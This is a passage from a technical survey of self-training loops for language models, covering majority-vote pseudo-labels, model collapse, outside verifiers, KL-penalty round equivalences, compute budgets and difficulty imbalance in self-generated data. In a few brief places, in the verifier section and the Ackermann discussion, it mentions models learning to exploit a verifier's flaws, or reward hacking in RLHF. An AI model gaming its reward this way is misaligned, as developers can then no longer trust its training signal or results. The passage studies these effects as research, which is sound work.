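On some tasks, self-judgement fails even in the first round. Song and colleagues tested models on 3,610 trivia questions, where the Qwen-2 family's accuracy ranged from 6.5% to 41.5%. Self-judgement never raised accuracy by more than 0.8 points for any model they tried, and it often lowered it. Their explanation is that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so checking the answer adds little.

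More recent work shows that this is too simple. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and tested the models after each pass through the data. The models could recognise a fact as true before they could state it, so a gap between the two abilities opened partway through learning and usually closed once they knew the fact well. Training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models' ability to state facts declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

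The same pattern appears in much larger models. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they showed it a proposed score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. A loop might therefore recover facts that a model recalls only some of the time. But they didn't test self-improvement, and they supplied the wrong scores themselves. A self-training model has to reject its own mistakes, which it already rates as plausible.

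A model can be unable to check answers to a task that is easy to check in principle, such as Sudoku. Song and colleagues used 288 four-by-four puzzles, in which each row, column and quarter must contain the numbers 1 to 4.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Filtering roughly tripled the largest model's accuracy, to about 26%, but didn't help the others. Even among models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen-1.5 had a positive gap but Llama 2 and Llama 3 didn't. A few lines of code could check these grids without error, so the missing information was easy to obtain, but most of the models couldn't provide it.

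### How a majority vote amplifies what the model already believes

When no answer key exists, developers often use the model's most common answer as the pseudo-label. A small example shows what happens when they repeat this. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability *p*. It answers three times, and the majority decides. The vote is right if all three answers are right, with probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). These add up to

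$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

Suppose also that training makes the model give the right answer exactly as often as the vote did. The next round then starts from that probability.

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.899 | 0.972 |
| 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.028 |

If the model's probability of answering a question correctly starts above one half, the model moves towards certainty in the right answer, and if it starts below, towards certainty in the wrong one. If this probability starts at 0.6 for half of the questions and 0.4 for the other half, average accuracy stays at exactly 50% in every round, while the model becomes almost certain of all its answers.

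Accuracy does rise if the model starts with a better than even chance of answering most questions correctly. If that chance is 0.6 on 70% of questions and 0.4 on the other 30%, accuracy goes from 54% to 69% over five rounds and approaches 70%. The original model would also score 70% if it took a very large vote on each question. The rounds let the trained model get close to that score with one sample per question instead of many, but they add nothing that the original model's answers didn't already contain. A single round with enough votes would have reached the same accuracy.

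Adding votes can reduce only part of the error in majority-vote labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a two-answer vote into two parts. One comes from sampling too few answers and shrinks exponentially as votes are added. The other comes from questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong, and no number of votes reduces it. If each sampled answer has a 40% chance of being right, three votes give the wrong label 65% of the time, and 101 votes about 98% of the time. A developer generally can't find these questions without outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

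*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning that rewards agreement with the model's majority answer. If the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, the model ends up always giving that answer. In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, majority-vote training at first matched training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Careful tuning delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With the most stable settings, accuracy fell after about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through the problems.

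He and colleagues also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using a related reward for confidence. The model's answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model grew more confident in the answer it already preferred.

In one of their results, which doesn't fit the simple voting example, they trained the model on single problems for which the most rewarded answer was usually wrong, and two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right. The example treats each question as separate, but training on one problem changes a model's answers to others. Greater confidence can bring out a correct answer elsewhere that was already fairly likely. The limit is therefore less rigid than the example suggests, but it still depends on which answers were likely before training.

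### Training with no filter at all

If the outputs aren't filtered, each model copies the last one, and only the copying errors accumulate. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the result model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The model first loses the rare parts of the original data. Later, its output bears little resemblance to that data and usually has much less variety.

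Finite samples are enough to make the loop lose information, even if each model fits its data perfectly. Suppose a phrase makes up one in a thousand of the items a model writes, and the next training set contains 1,000 items. The chance that the phrase doesn't appear is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. Other phrases disappear in the same way until only one remains. Limits on what a network can represent and flaws in the training procedure add further errors.

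Shumailov and colleagues tested this in a language model. They fine-tuned a network with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives real text a higher probability. The model trained on real text scored 34. Training later models only on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, but when the researchers kept a random 10% of the real text in each round, the increase was minor. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which may have narrowed the output faster than ordinary sampling would.

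This experiment mostly replaced old data with new. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories, used each one to generate a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. Loss on held-out original stories rose from round to round when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated it.

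Accumulation also gives each model more data to train on, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which the generated collection grew to the same size but contained no original stories. Performance still got worse, though more slowly. The three methods rank in the same order in their analysis of linear models. If the first model's error is 1, round *i* adds about 1 to the total when new data replace old, about 1/*i* when the replacement sets grow, and at most 1/*i*² when data accumulate.

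| Training data | Error after 10 rounds | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced each round | 10 | Grows in proportion to the rounds |
| Replaced by growing sets | 2.9 | Grows with the logarithm of the rounds |
| Accumulated | At most 1.5 | Never above 1.64 |

Accumulating data prevents collapse here, but in the linear model the bound still sits above the first model's error. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, ask when the error can fall below that level. They study a simple model that estimates next-token probabilities by counting. Each new dataset has *n* examples, of which a fraction α come fresh from the real source and the rest from the previous model. If R is the expected squared error and R₀ its value for the first model, then

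$$R_t = R_0 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)(1-\alpha)^2 R_{t-1}$$

With no fresh data, the error almost doubles after one round, almost triples after two, and keeps rising towards *n* times its first value. With a quarter of the data fresh, it levels off at about 2.3 times the first value, and with half fresh, at about 1.3 times. To get below the first model's error, the datasets also have to grow. If they grow without limit and the fresh fraction stays above some fixed level, the error falls to zero. In a test with a small GPT-2 model trained on film plots, training only on generated data led to a severe collapse. Accumulating data kept performance roughly stable, and only the run that kept receiving new human-written plots improved.

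Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove a more general version of the argument. If the second dataset depends on the truth only through the first, then for any way of fitting a model to the second, some way of using the first does at least as well on average. This method generates the second dataset from the first many times, fits a model to each version and averages the results. Averaging never increases the expected error under the usual convex measures of error.

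This theorem also covers a model that filters its own answers, because its judgements come from the same training as its answers. The theorem rules out new information from such a loop, but the model may still improve by making better use of what it has already learned. This is because the theorem compares the second dataset with the best possible use of the first, and ordinary training falls well short of that. For example, Anthony and colleagues' Hex programs got much stronger by working out what the rules of the game imply, even though those rules already contain everything there is to know about good play.

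### The OLMo-2 experiments

Studies of collapse often use very small models and unfiltered text, while studies of self-improvement use capable models and carefully filtered answers. To separate the effect of the model from that of filtering, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, trained capable models on their own unfiltered text. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model family whose original training data are public. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens of text and then continued its general training on them. It started each text from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

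The table shows the average score on six standard tests for the runs that started from nothing.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |

The losses are small but steady, and the other starting points gave similar results. Neither a more capable model nor a filter based on perplexity led to self-improvement. To test the filter, Nakamura and colleagues used the 7B model to generate three times as much text as they needed, then kept the most predictable third, the least predictable third or the middle third. None of these beat the original model's average. Perplexity measures how typical a text is for the model, which is a poor guide to whether the text is correct or useful.

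The generated data also got worse from round to round. Nakamura and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare samples of generated text with samples of the original training data. For the 7B model starting from nothing, GPT-4o rated the generated sample better 10.8% of the time in round one, 6.2% in round two and 1.4% in round three. The variety of the text, measured by how similar the samples were to one another, was not consistently related to test scores.

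In a control experiment, the same models trained on a billion tokens of real text from a later stage of OLMo-2's own training. The 7B model's average rose to 60.6, which suggests that the generated text caused its decline. The evidence is weaker for the 13B model, whose average stayed at 65.3 on real text, though that was still better than its result on generated text.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-improvement succeeds, the gains probably come from pipelines that people design, choosing prompts, tasks and filters that bring in outside intelligence. Their experiments clearly show that the loop fails without such pipelines. The experiments are less direct evidence about why it works with them, because no run added a correctness filter to the same procedure to test whether the decline became a gain.

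### What an outside verifier adds

The main reply to this argument is that many loops filter the model's outputs with an external verifier, such as an answer key, a compiler or a proof checker, instead of the model's own judgement. The verifier depends on facts that the model may not know, so the filtered data depend on the truth through the verifier as well as through the model, and Bakshi and Chakraborty's theorem no longer applies. According to He and colleagues, such a verifier also doesn't become less reliable as the model produces harder work, as long as the model doesn't learn to exploit the verifier's flaws during training.

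Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. Without a verifier, the digits degraded badly. When a verifier gave a yes-or-no verdict on each sample, the digits became sharp and looked comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 images in the collection.

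In their theory, the verifier has its own estimate of the truth and accepts samples that are close enough to it. Over many rounds, the model moves to the centre of what the verifier accepts. The verifier's strictness affects how quickly this happens but not where the model ends up. If the verifier's estimate is slightly wrong, the model may improve at first, pass close to the truth and then get worse again. With an outside verifier, the gains are therefore limited by the verifier's knowledge rather than the model's own.

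The amount of information per verdict also changes as the model improves. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and it carries a full bit only if both outcomes are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% or 99% of the time, a verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, because the outcome is easy to predict. If the model always succeeds or always fails, a verdict carries no information.

The supply of new information runs down even faster when the problems and answer key are fixed. Once the key has accepted a final answer to a problem, the developer knows the right answer, so the key can add new information only about problems the model hasn't yet solved. Further rounds on solved problems may still help by providing better-reasoned solutions or more practice. A compiler or proof checker can check new programs or proofs without an answer key, for as long as someone, or the model itself,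 supplies problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

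## The case for staying with the first round's data

An outside verifier can add information to any model's answers, including the first model's. A developer who wants more of that information can sample more answers from the original model, train on them for longer, or loosen the penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one. The sceptical view is that later rounds mostly do these same things indirectly. A theorem supports this view when there is no outside verifier. Bakshi and Chakraborty proved that the best use of the first dataset is then at least as good as any use of the second, even if the second includes the first.

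Few researchers defend this view outright. Most raise it as an explanation to rule out before they credit their own method. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) warns that a growing dataset could account for gains that look like better reasoning, so its method keeps one solution per question in each round and discards the previous round's. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) uses extra passes over first-round data as a control, and *SELF* (2023) compares one round with three on the same number of prompts. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) comes closest to endorsing the view, since it trains on a fixed set of answers collected in advance and reports competitive results on hard reasoning tests. But it argues mainly against online reinforcement learning and mentions repeated rounds only as a possible middle way.

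### Two calculations for an ideal model

The derivation behind ReST-EM implies that, with unlimited samples, exact fitting and a perfect verifier, one round removes every wrong answer, so a second round leaves the model unchanged.

If a flawed verifier makes the same mistakes every time, the proportions of right and wrong answers also stop changing after round one. For example, if it always accepts 8 as an answer to the baker's problem, that answer passes the filter in every round. Further rounds help only if the verifier's judgements are independent from one round to the next. If it then accepts right answers at a rate *a* and wrong ones at a rate *b*, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by *a*/*b*. But a developer could get the same effect by checking each first-round answer several times and keeping only those that pass every check.

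The other calculation extends the earlier result that two rounds with a KL penalty match one round with half the penalty. With a fixed reward *r* and the latest model as each round's reference, *T* rounds turn the original model's probabilities p₀ into

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{T r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,e^{T r(y')/\beta}}$$

One round with a penalty of β/*T* gives exactly the same model as *T* rounds with a penalty of β. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves this for repeated fine-tuning on weighted answers, and *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) derives the same round-by-round update for DPO. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each round multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β).

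The table applies both calculations to the baker's problem, starting from the first-round success rate of 37.5%.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Single round with the same result as three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | 100% | 100% | 100% | The first |
| Independent verdicts, *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.4 | 54.5% | 70.6% | 82.8% | Three checks per answer |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 62.0% | 81.6% | 92.3% | β = 1/3 |

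Ranking answers instead of passing or failing them leads to a similar equivalence. *BOND* (2024) uses the fact that picking the best of N answers in each of M rounds gives the same distribution as picking the best of N^M answers from the original model. Three rounds of best-of-four therefore match one round of best-of-64, but they need a total of 12 samples per training example instead of 64.

Shu and colleagues turned the penalty calculation into a training method. They sample once from the original model, weight each answer in proportion to e^(r/β), and fine-tune on right and wrong answers together. To imitate three rounds at β = 1, they give a right answer about 20 times the weight of a wrong one. On competition mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way reached 62.0%, compared with 61.4% for online reinforcement learning. Training took 14 hours instead of 56, with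 the sampling done beforehand. Each score comes from a single run, so the 0.6-point difference means little, but fixed data were evidently enough to match online training in this setting.

### What is left for a second round to do

Another round can beat a better-tuned first round only where the ideal assumptions fail:

- Samples are limited, so the first model's data may miss right answers that it rarely writes.
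- Fine-tuning fits the filtered answers imperfectly, and several small steps may end somewhere different from one large step.
- Training on solved problems may help the model solve others.
- The verifier may change, for example when a model that judges its own answers becomes a better judge.

A changed verifier is the weakest of these reasons for new samples, because a developer could use the new verifier to filter the first round's answers again.

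Together, limited samples and learning from other problems favor sampling over several rounds. Shu and colleagues prove that spreading the same number of samples over several rounds makes at least one right answer more likely. Suppose the first model solves a problem 1% of the time and β is 0.5. Exact updates would raise the rate to 7% and then 36%, so three batches of 32 samples, one from each model, would almost certainly include a right answer. Taking all 96 samples from the first model would give a 62% chance.

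But exact updates make right answers more likely even before the model has sampled one. In practice, a problem with no accepted answers adds nothing to the training set, and the model gets better at it only through what it learns from other problems. If that learning doesn't transfer, the three batches also have a 62% chance. The advantage of later rounds on unsolved problems therefore depends on this transfer, which the theorem assumes.

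Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the case of imperfect fitting directly in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model for the training reward and a separate, larger one to stand in for true quality. One run kept the original reference model with β at 0.06. The other used a β of 0.3 and reset the reference to the latest model every 200 steps, so by the calculation the two should match after five resets. At that point their training rewards were roughly equal, but true quality was clearly higher with resets. No fixed β closed the gap, and lowering β in steps, as the calculation would suggest, only narrowed it.

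Their explanation is that long training between resets moves the model to a region where small changes in its weights barely affect the reward, and where the reward model is more accurate. A looser penalty therefore doesn't explain the whole gain in this case. Resets raised this model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, but they didn't help a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On general instructions, they did slightly worse than an ordinary penalty at two of three model sizes. Both runs drew fresh samples throughout, so the experiment doesn't test whether first-round data would have been enough.

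Extra rounds can also do harm when the model fits its data imperfectly. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) analyses a linear model that has more parameters than training examples and is repeatedly retrained on its own predictions. Each round removes some of the noise the model picked up from the original labels, but also some of the signal. The error first falls and then rises, so there is a best number of rounds even though no round adds new information.

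### What a fair comparison has to match

A later round usually differs from the first in several ways besides the model that wrote the data. A fair comparison has to match five things:

1. Examples. A better model gets more answers accepted, so its training set grows. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a model to judge answers to questions about images, and the share of generated data that passed the filter rose from 19% to 43% by the fourth round. In a comparison of two filters, cutting the majority-vote dataset to the size of the one filtered by correct answers lowered its performance.
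2. Training steps, including how the learning rate falls. In an image-labelling experiment, *The Last Mile to Supervised Performance* (2024) found that repeated self-training beat one longer run by 0.8 points. But the learning rate fell faster within each round, which gave the repeated version an early lead for reasons unrelated to its labels.
3. Sampling compute, counting rejected answers as well as accepted ones.
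4. The starting model. If round three continues from round two's model, the first-round data need a run that also continues from that model.
5. The reference model and penalty. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) points out that keeping the original reference and updating it each round pursue different goals. With updates, the fair rival to *T* rounds is one round at β/*T*.

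No single experiment can match everything. If the later model gets more answers accepted from the same number of samples, cutting its dataset to the size of the first round's removes a real advantage. Researchers can match the number of examples to test whether later data are better per example, or match total compute to test whether another round is worth running.

### A compute budget for three rounds

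In this example, the model generates 32 solutions to each of 7,500 problems in every round. At 500 tokens per solution, that is 120 million tokens. If 40,000 solutions pass the filter and the model trains on them three times, it trains on 60 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, so a round takes about as much compute as generating 300 million tokens. The table compares three such rounds, each restarting from the original model, with two ways to use the same compute in a single round.

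| | Three rounds | One round, longer training | One round, more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions sampled per problem | 96 | 96 | 192 |
| Tokens generated (millions) | 360 | 360 | 720 |
| Training tokens in all (millions) | 180 | 180 | 60 |
| Training tokens for the final model (millions) | 60 | 180 | 60 |
| Total cost, as tokens generated (millions) | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Skipping two rounds of fine-tuning frees enough compute for another 96 samples per problem, for a total of 192. In Liu and colleagues' theory, both more questions and more answers per question strengthen a round's guarantee. If the first model solves a problem 2% of the time, 192 samples have a 98% chance of including a right answer. A third-round model with 32 samples would need a success rate of about 11% to match that. To match 96 first-round samples, it would need only about 6%. The required rate is lower if the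 developer also keeps the data from earlier rounds.

Measuring by clock time can lead to a different answer, because a model generates tokens one after another but trains on a whole solution at once. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, generating a batch of answers took 7.4 seconds and updating the model took 0.06 seconds. At that ratio, skipping two rounds of fine-tuning would save too little time to generate even one extra sample per problem. A fair comparison would then be between three rounds and one round with 96 samples per problem and as much extra training as helps.

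### How much training the same data can support

Extra training on the same examples can help a great deal. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on long written reasoning. Every run in the table made 51,200 updates on one example each, so runs with more passes over the data used fewer different examples. Accuracy is the average over GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and two years of the AIME competition.

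| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Repeating the same data more than doubled accuracy in all three models, even though Kopiczko and colleagues had chosen the learning rate that worked best for a single pass. A gain of a few points from a second or third round is small by comparison, so an experiment that doesn't match the number of passes provides little evidence about whether the later data are better.

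The gains stopped around when the models had memorised their training examples. After 16 passes, Olmo3-7B's top prediction matched 98% of the tokens in its training solutions. More passes left its accuracy flat but lowered that of both Qwen models, and the smaller one peaked earlier and fell further. Loss on held-out solutions rose even while test accuracy improved, so it was a poor guide to when to stop training. Repetition didn't cause extra forgetting, since MMLU scores fell less with many passes over 200 examples than with one pass over a larger set.

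Much of the improvement came from learning to finish answers within the length limit. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions may come from harder problems, and that repetition may bring out abilities the model already has. If so, correctness, which a verifier selects for, mattered little here.

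These results only partly support staying with first-round data, because other models wrote the solutions. A model usually finds its own solutions more probable than another model's, so it learns less from repeating them. The value of adding more data also depended on which model wrote it. With solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the budget from 6,400 to 25,600 updates raised the best pass rate from 55.0% to 66.6%. With solutions from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the same increase lowered it from 54.0% to 49.5%. A larger first round from a weak model might therefore give disappointing results, even with a compute budget that favours it.

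The safe number of passes depends on the task and the labels. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites a plateau at around ten passes over mathematics data for SmolLM2, a small open model. With pseudo-labels, a model that memorises its own mistakes will also repeat them when it labels the data again. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) found this in a system that labels emotion and emphasis in speech. With 50 passes between labelling rounds, one measure of label accuracy fell from about 0.45 to 0.24, while the loop stayed stable with 3 or 10.

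First-round data also become outdated as the model learns from them. In the baker's problem, the original model once answered 18, but the second-round model never did. A DPO pair that rejects 18 would keep training the model against a mistake it no longer makes. Fresh samples would show the mistakes that remain, such as forgetting the rolls already sold.

Fresh answers aren't always more useful. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared answers sampled during DPO training with answers from a fixed dataset. The sampled answers were three times as effective as the fixed ones for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The paper's explanation is that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and benefits from high-quality ones only later. If so, a model at the early stage may gain more from a varied fixed dataset than from another round of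 its own answers.

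## Whether the data measurably improve from round to round

Most papers on repeated rounds report only the trained model's test scores, which can rise through extra training even if the data stay the same. A few also measure how many answers in each round's data are right, how hard the problems are, and how many of them the model still gets wrong.

### Spreadsheet formulas with a known answer

In *Formula SPIN*, Xie (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to turn questions about a table into spreadsheet formulas, first on about 53,000 questions with reference formulas and then in four rounds. In each round, the model wrote its own formulas for the training questions, and a program ran each formula and its reference on the same table.

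| Round | Identical to the reference (%) | Same result (%) | Syntax errors (%) | Test score of the model that wrote them (% identical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.4 | 83.9 | 4.6 | 68.2 |
| 2 | 73.8 | 85.6 | 3.3 | 70.1 |
| 3 | 75.2 | 87.4 | 2.5 | 72.5 |
| 4 | 76.1 | 88.3 | 1.8 | 74.1 |

The formulas improved on all three measures in every round, but the gain in identical formulas shrank from 2.4 points to 1.4 and then 0.9. Because the questions stay the same, the data mostly reflect the accuracy of the model that generated them. They score slightly higher than the model does on the test set, which Xie attributes to a filter that discards low-confidence formulas.

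After the fourth round the model scored 74.9% on the test set, and Xie found little to gain from going beyond three or four rounds. The fourth round used a learning rate one-fifth of that used in the other rounds, which may explain part of the slowdown in improvement. Extra training on the original data didn't produce the same gains. Three more passes over the reference formulas raised the share of formulas identical to the reference by 0.6 points but lowered the share with the right result by 1.9 points.

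The method trains on pairs in which the reference formula is chosen and the model's formula is rejected, so more correct formulas aren't automatically better training data. The method discards formulas that match the reference exactly or fail to run. It gives full weight to those with a wrong result, and at most a quarter of that to those with the right result in a different form. If syntax errors account for every formula that fails to run, the share with full weight fell from 11.5% in round one to 9.9% in round four. As the formulas became more correct, they contained fewer mistakes to learn from, although Xie describes a virtuous cycle in which a stronger model writes better data.

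The gains also depended on running the formulas. SPIN, the self-play method Xie builds on, treats every formula that differs from the reference as wrong. SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 always give the same total, and either may be the reference for a given question, so SPIN makes the same formula more likely in one example and less likely in another. Performance with SPIN got worse after the first round.

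### Why labels can get worse while the model improves

Xie's questions and reference formulas stay fixed, but in *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) the problems change every round and there is no answer key. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes problems, and another, the Solver, answers them. Training rewards the Challenger for problems near the limit of the Solver's ability, and the Solver's most common answer to each problem becomes its pseudo-label. According to VentureBeat, the share of these labels that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third.

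This fall doesn't mean the Solver got worse. In the earlier example of three votes between two answers, a model that is right with probability *p* produces a correct label with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The table uses invented values of *p*, chosen to come close to the reported figures.

| | First-round problems | Third-round problems |
|---|---|---|
| First-round Solver | *p* = 0.70, labels 78% right | *p* = 0.50, labels 50% right |
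| Third-round Solver | *p* = 0.80, labels 90% right | *p* = 0.59, labels 63% right |

The later Solver is better on both sets of problems, but label accuracy still falls from 78% to 63% because each Solver labels only the problems from its own round. If the Challenger always targets problems on which the Solver is unsure, the vote stays in its least reliable range, however good the Solver becomes.

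The reported figures compare the labels with the answers of a stronger model, such as GPT-4. That model's own mistakes on harder problems may account for some of the fall in measured accuracy, but more than a third of the third-round labels were apparently wrong. Huang told VentureBeat that this was a fundamental problem for models that train on their own problems and answers.

### The growing share of easy problems

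Checking solutions against an answer key removes those with wrong final answers, but easy questions can still dominate the data. With 16 attempts per question, a question the model solves 90% of the time supplies about 14 examples, while one it solves 5% of the time supplies fewer than one on average. ReST-EM therefore caps the number of solutions per problem.

*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) measured this imbalance in models that take images as well as text. The researchers ran five rounds on 7,980 mathematics questions, restarting from the original model each time and keeping every response that matched the answer key. The original dataset covered five levels of difficulty fairly evenly. In the self-generated data, the easiest level made up 51.1% of the examples and the hardest was nearly absent.

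The imbalance toward easy questions grew over the rounds. Questions that the model solved in all four attempts took up a growing share of the data, and those it solved only once took up a shrinking share. Part of this shift occurred because the model learned to solve some hard questions reliably.

The shortness of the answers is more worrying. Self-generated answers averaged 277 tokens, compared with 395 in the original data, and some had fewer than ten tokens and no reasoning. Answers to the hardest questions were the longest in the first round, but by the fifth they had shrunk by 56.5% to an average of 136 tokens and were the shortest. The filter did nothing to preserve reasoning, because a bare guess passed whenever it matched the answer key.

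More attempts per question helped only at first. After one round, the model trained with 16 attempts per question scored 3.9 points higher than the one trained with 4. After five rounds, it scored 0.4 points lower than the 4-attempt model.

### Four ways to restore the balance

Guo and colleagues tested four corrections. If a model attempts each of three questions eight times and solves the first question every time, the second four times and the third once, then without a correction the third question supplies one of the 13 examples.

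1. Clipping keeps at most four correct answers per question, chosen at random. The questions then supply 4, 4 and 1 examples.
2. Padding repeats the correct answers until every solved question appears eight times, so the questions supply 8 examples each.
3. Adaptive resampling gives each question as many extra attempts as it had failures: 0, 4 and 7. At the same success rates, these attempts would add about two correct answers to the second question and one to the third.
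4. Guided resampling takes a correct answer to a rarely solved question and splits it into steps. The model then finishes the solution from different points along the way, and the new solutions that reach the right answer join the data.

The table shows average accuracy on three tests after five rounds.

| Correction | Qwen2-VL-7B, 8 attempts | Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 attempts | InternVL2.5-4B, 8 attempts | InternVL2.5-4B, 16 attempts |
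|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 41.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| Clipping | 41.8 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 47.9 |
| Padding | 42.8 | 42.3 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive resampling | 42.5 | 42.0 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Guided resampling | 42.3 | 43.9 | 50.8 | 50.0 |

Padding and guided resampling helped in all four settings, by about 1.7 points on average. For Qwen2-VL-7B with 16 attempts, padding cut the share of data at the easiest level from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the share at the hardest level from 1.5% to 6.6%. Padding adds no new solutions, so its gain must come from giving hard questions more weight or from longer training. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the model makes one pass over the data and therefore trains longer on the larger padded dataset.

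Only adaptive resampling can add a question that the model failed on every first attempt, because the other three corrections need at least one correct answer to start from.

### Recovering failed attempts and removing repetition

In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in text-only models answering medical exam questions. Each model first learned from 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, then made ten attempts at each of about 8,300 other questions. Even the 7-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at more than 500 of them. The paper's method, HSIR, corrects the data in two stages.

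The first stage recovers correct answers from failed attempts:

1. Search each failed solution for a step that states the right answer before the model changes course.
2. Cut the solution after that step and add a marker that ends the reasoning.
3. Have the model write a final answer five times and keep the correct ones.
4. If a question now has more than ten correct solutions, keep ten at random.

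On nearly 70% of the questions where all ten attempts failed, at least one attempt stated the right answer along the way. Recovering these attempts took about a quarter of the time needed to generate full solutions.

A rambling solution to a multiple-choice question may mention several options, so cutting it short at this stage can make a passing guess look like a conclusion. One recovered solution in the paper ends by suggesting that the answer is perhaps D, if the options don't include a certain drug. Like STaR's hints, the method covers more hard questions but may let in more unsound reasoning.

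The second stage removes correct solutions that keep repeating themselves. Zhong and colleagues feed each solution back into the model and take the list of numbers, or vector, that its middle layer computes for each token. In a repetitive solution, many of these vectors are nearly alike. Let H be the matrix of these vectors and J the matrix that subtracts averages. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of HᵀJH, and the weights *a*, taken from the model's attention to each token, sum to 1, then

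$$\text{Score} = \sum_u a_u \log \lambda_u$$

The eigenvalues measure how widely the vectors spread in different directions. When vectors are nearly identical, some eigenvalues are close to zero, which lowers the score. For example, with two tokens and equal weights, eigenvalues of 1 and 1 give a score of 0, while 1.9 and 0.1 give −0.83. For each question, HSIR drops solutions that score more than half a standard deviation below the average.

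Choosing the shortest solutions instead made answers shorter but lowered accuracy in a preliminary test. Length alone is a poor measure of quality because shorter answers can contain less repetition, as they did with HSIR, or leave out reasoning, as in Guo and colleagues' data.

The next table gives average accuracy for three Qwen2.5 models on medical questions and grade-school word problems.

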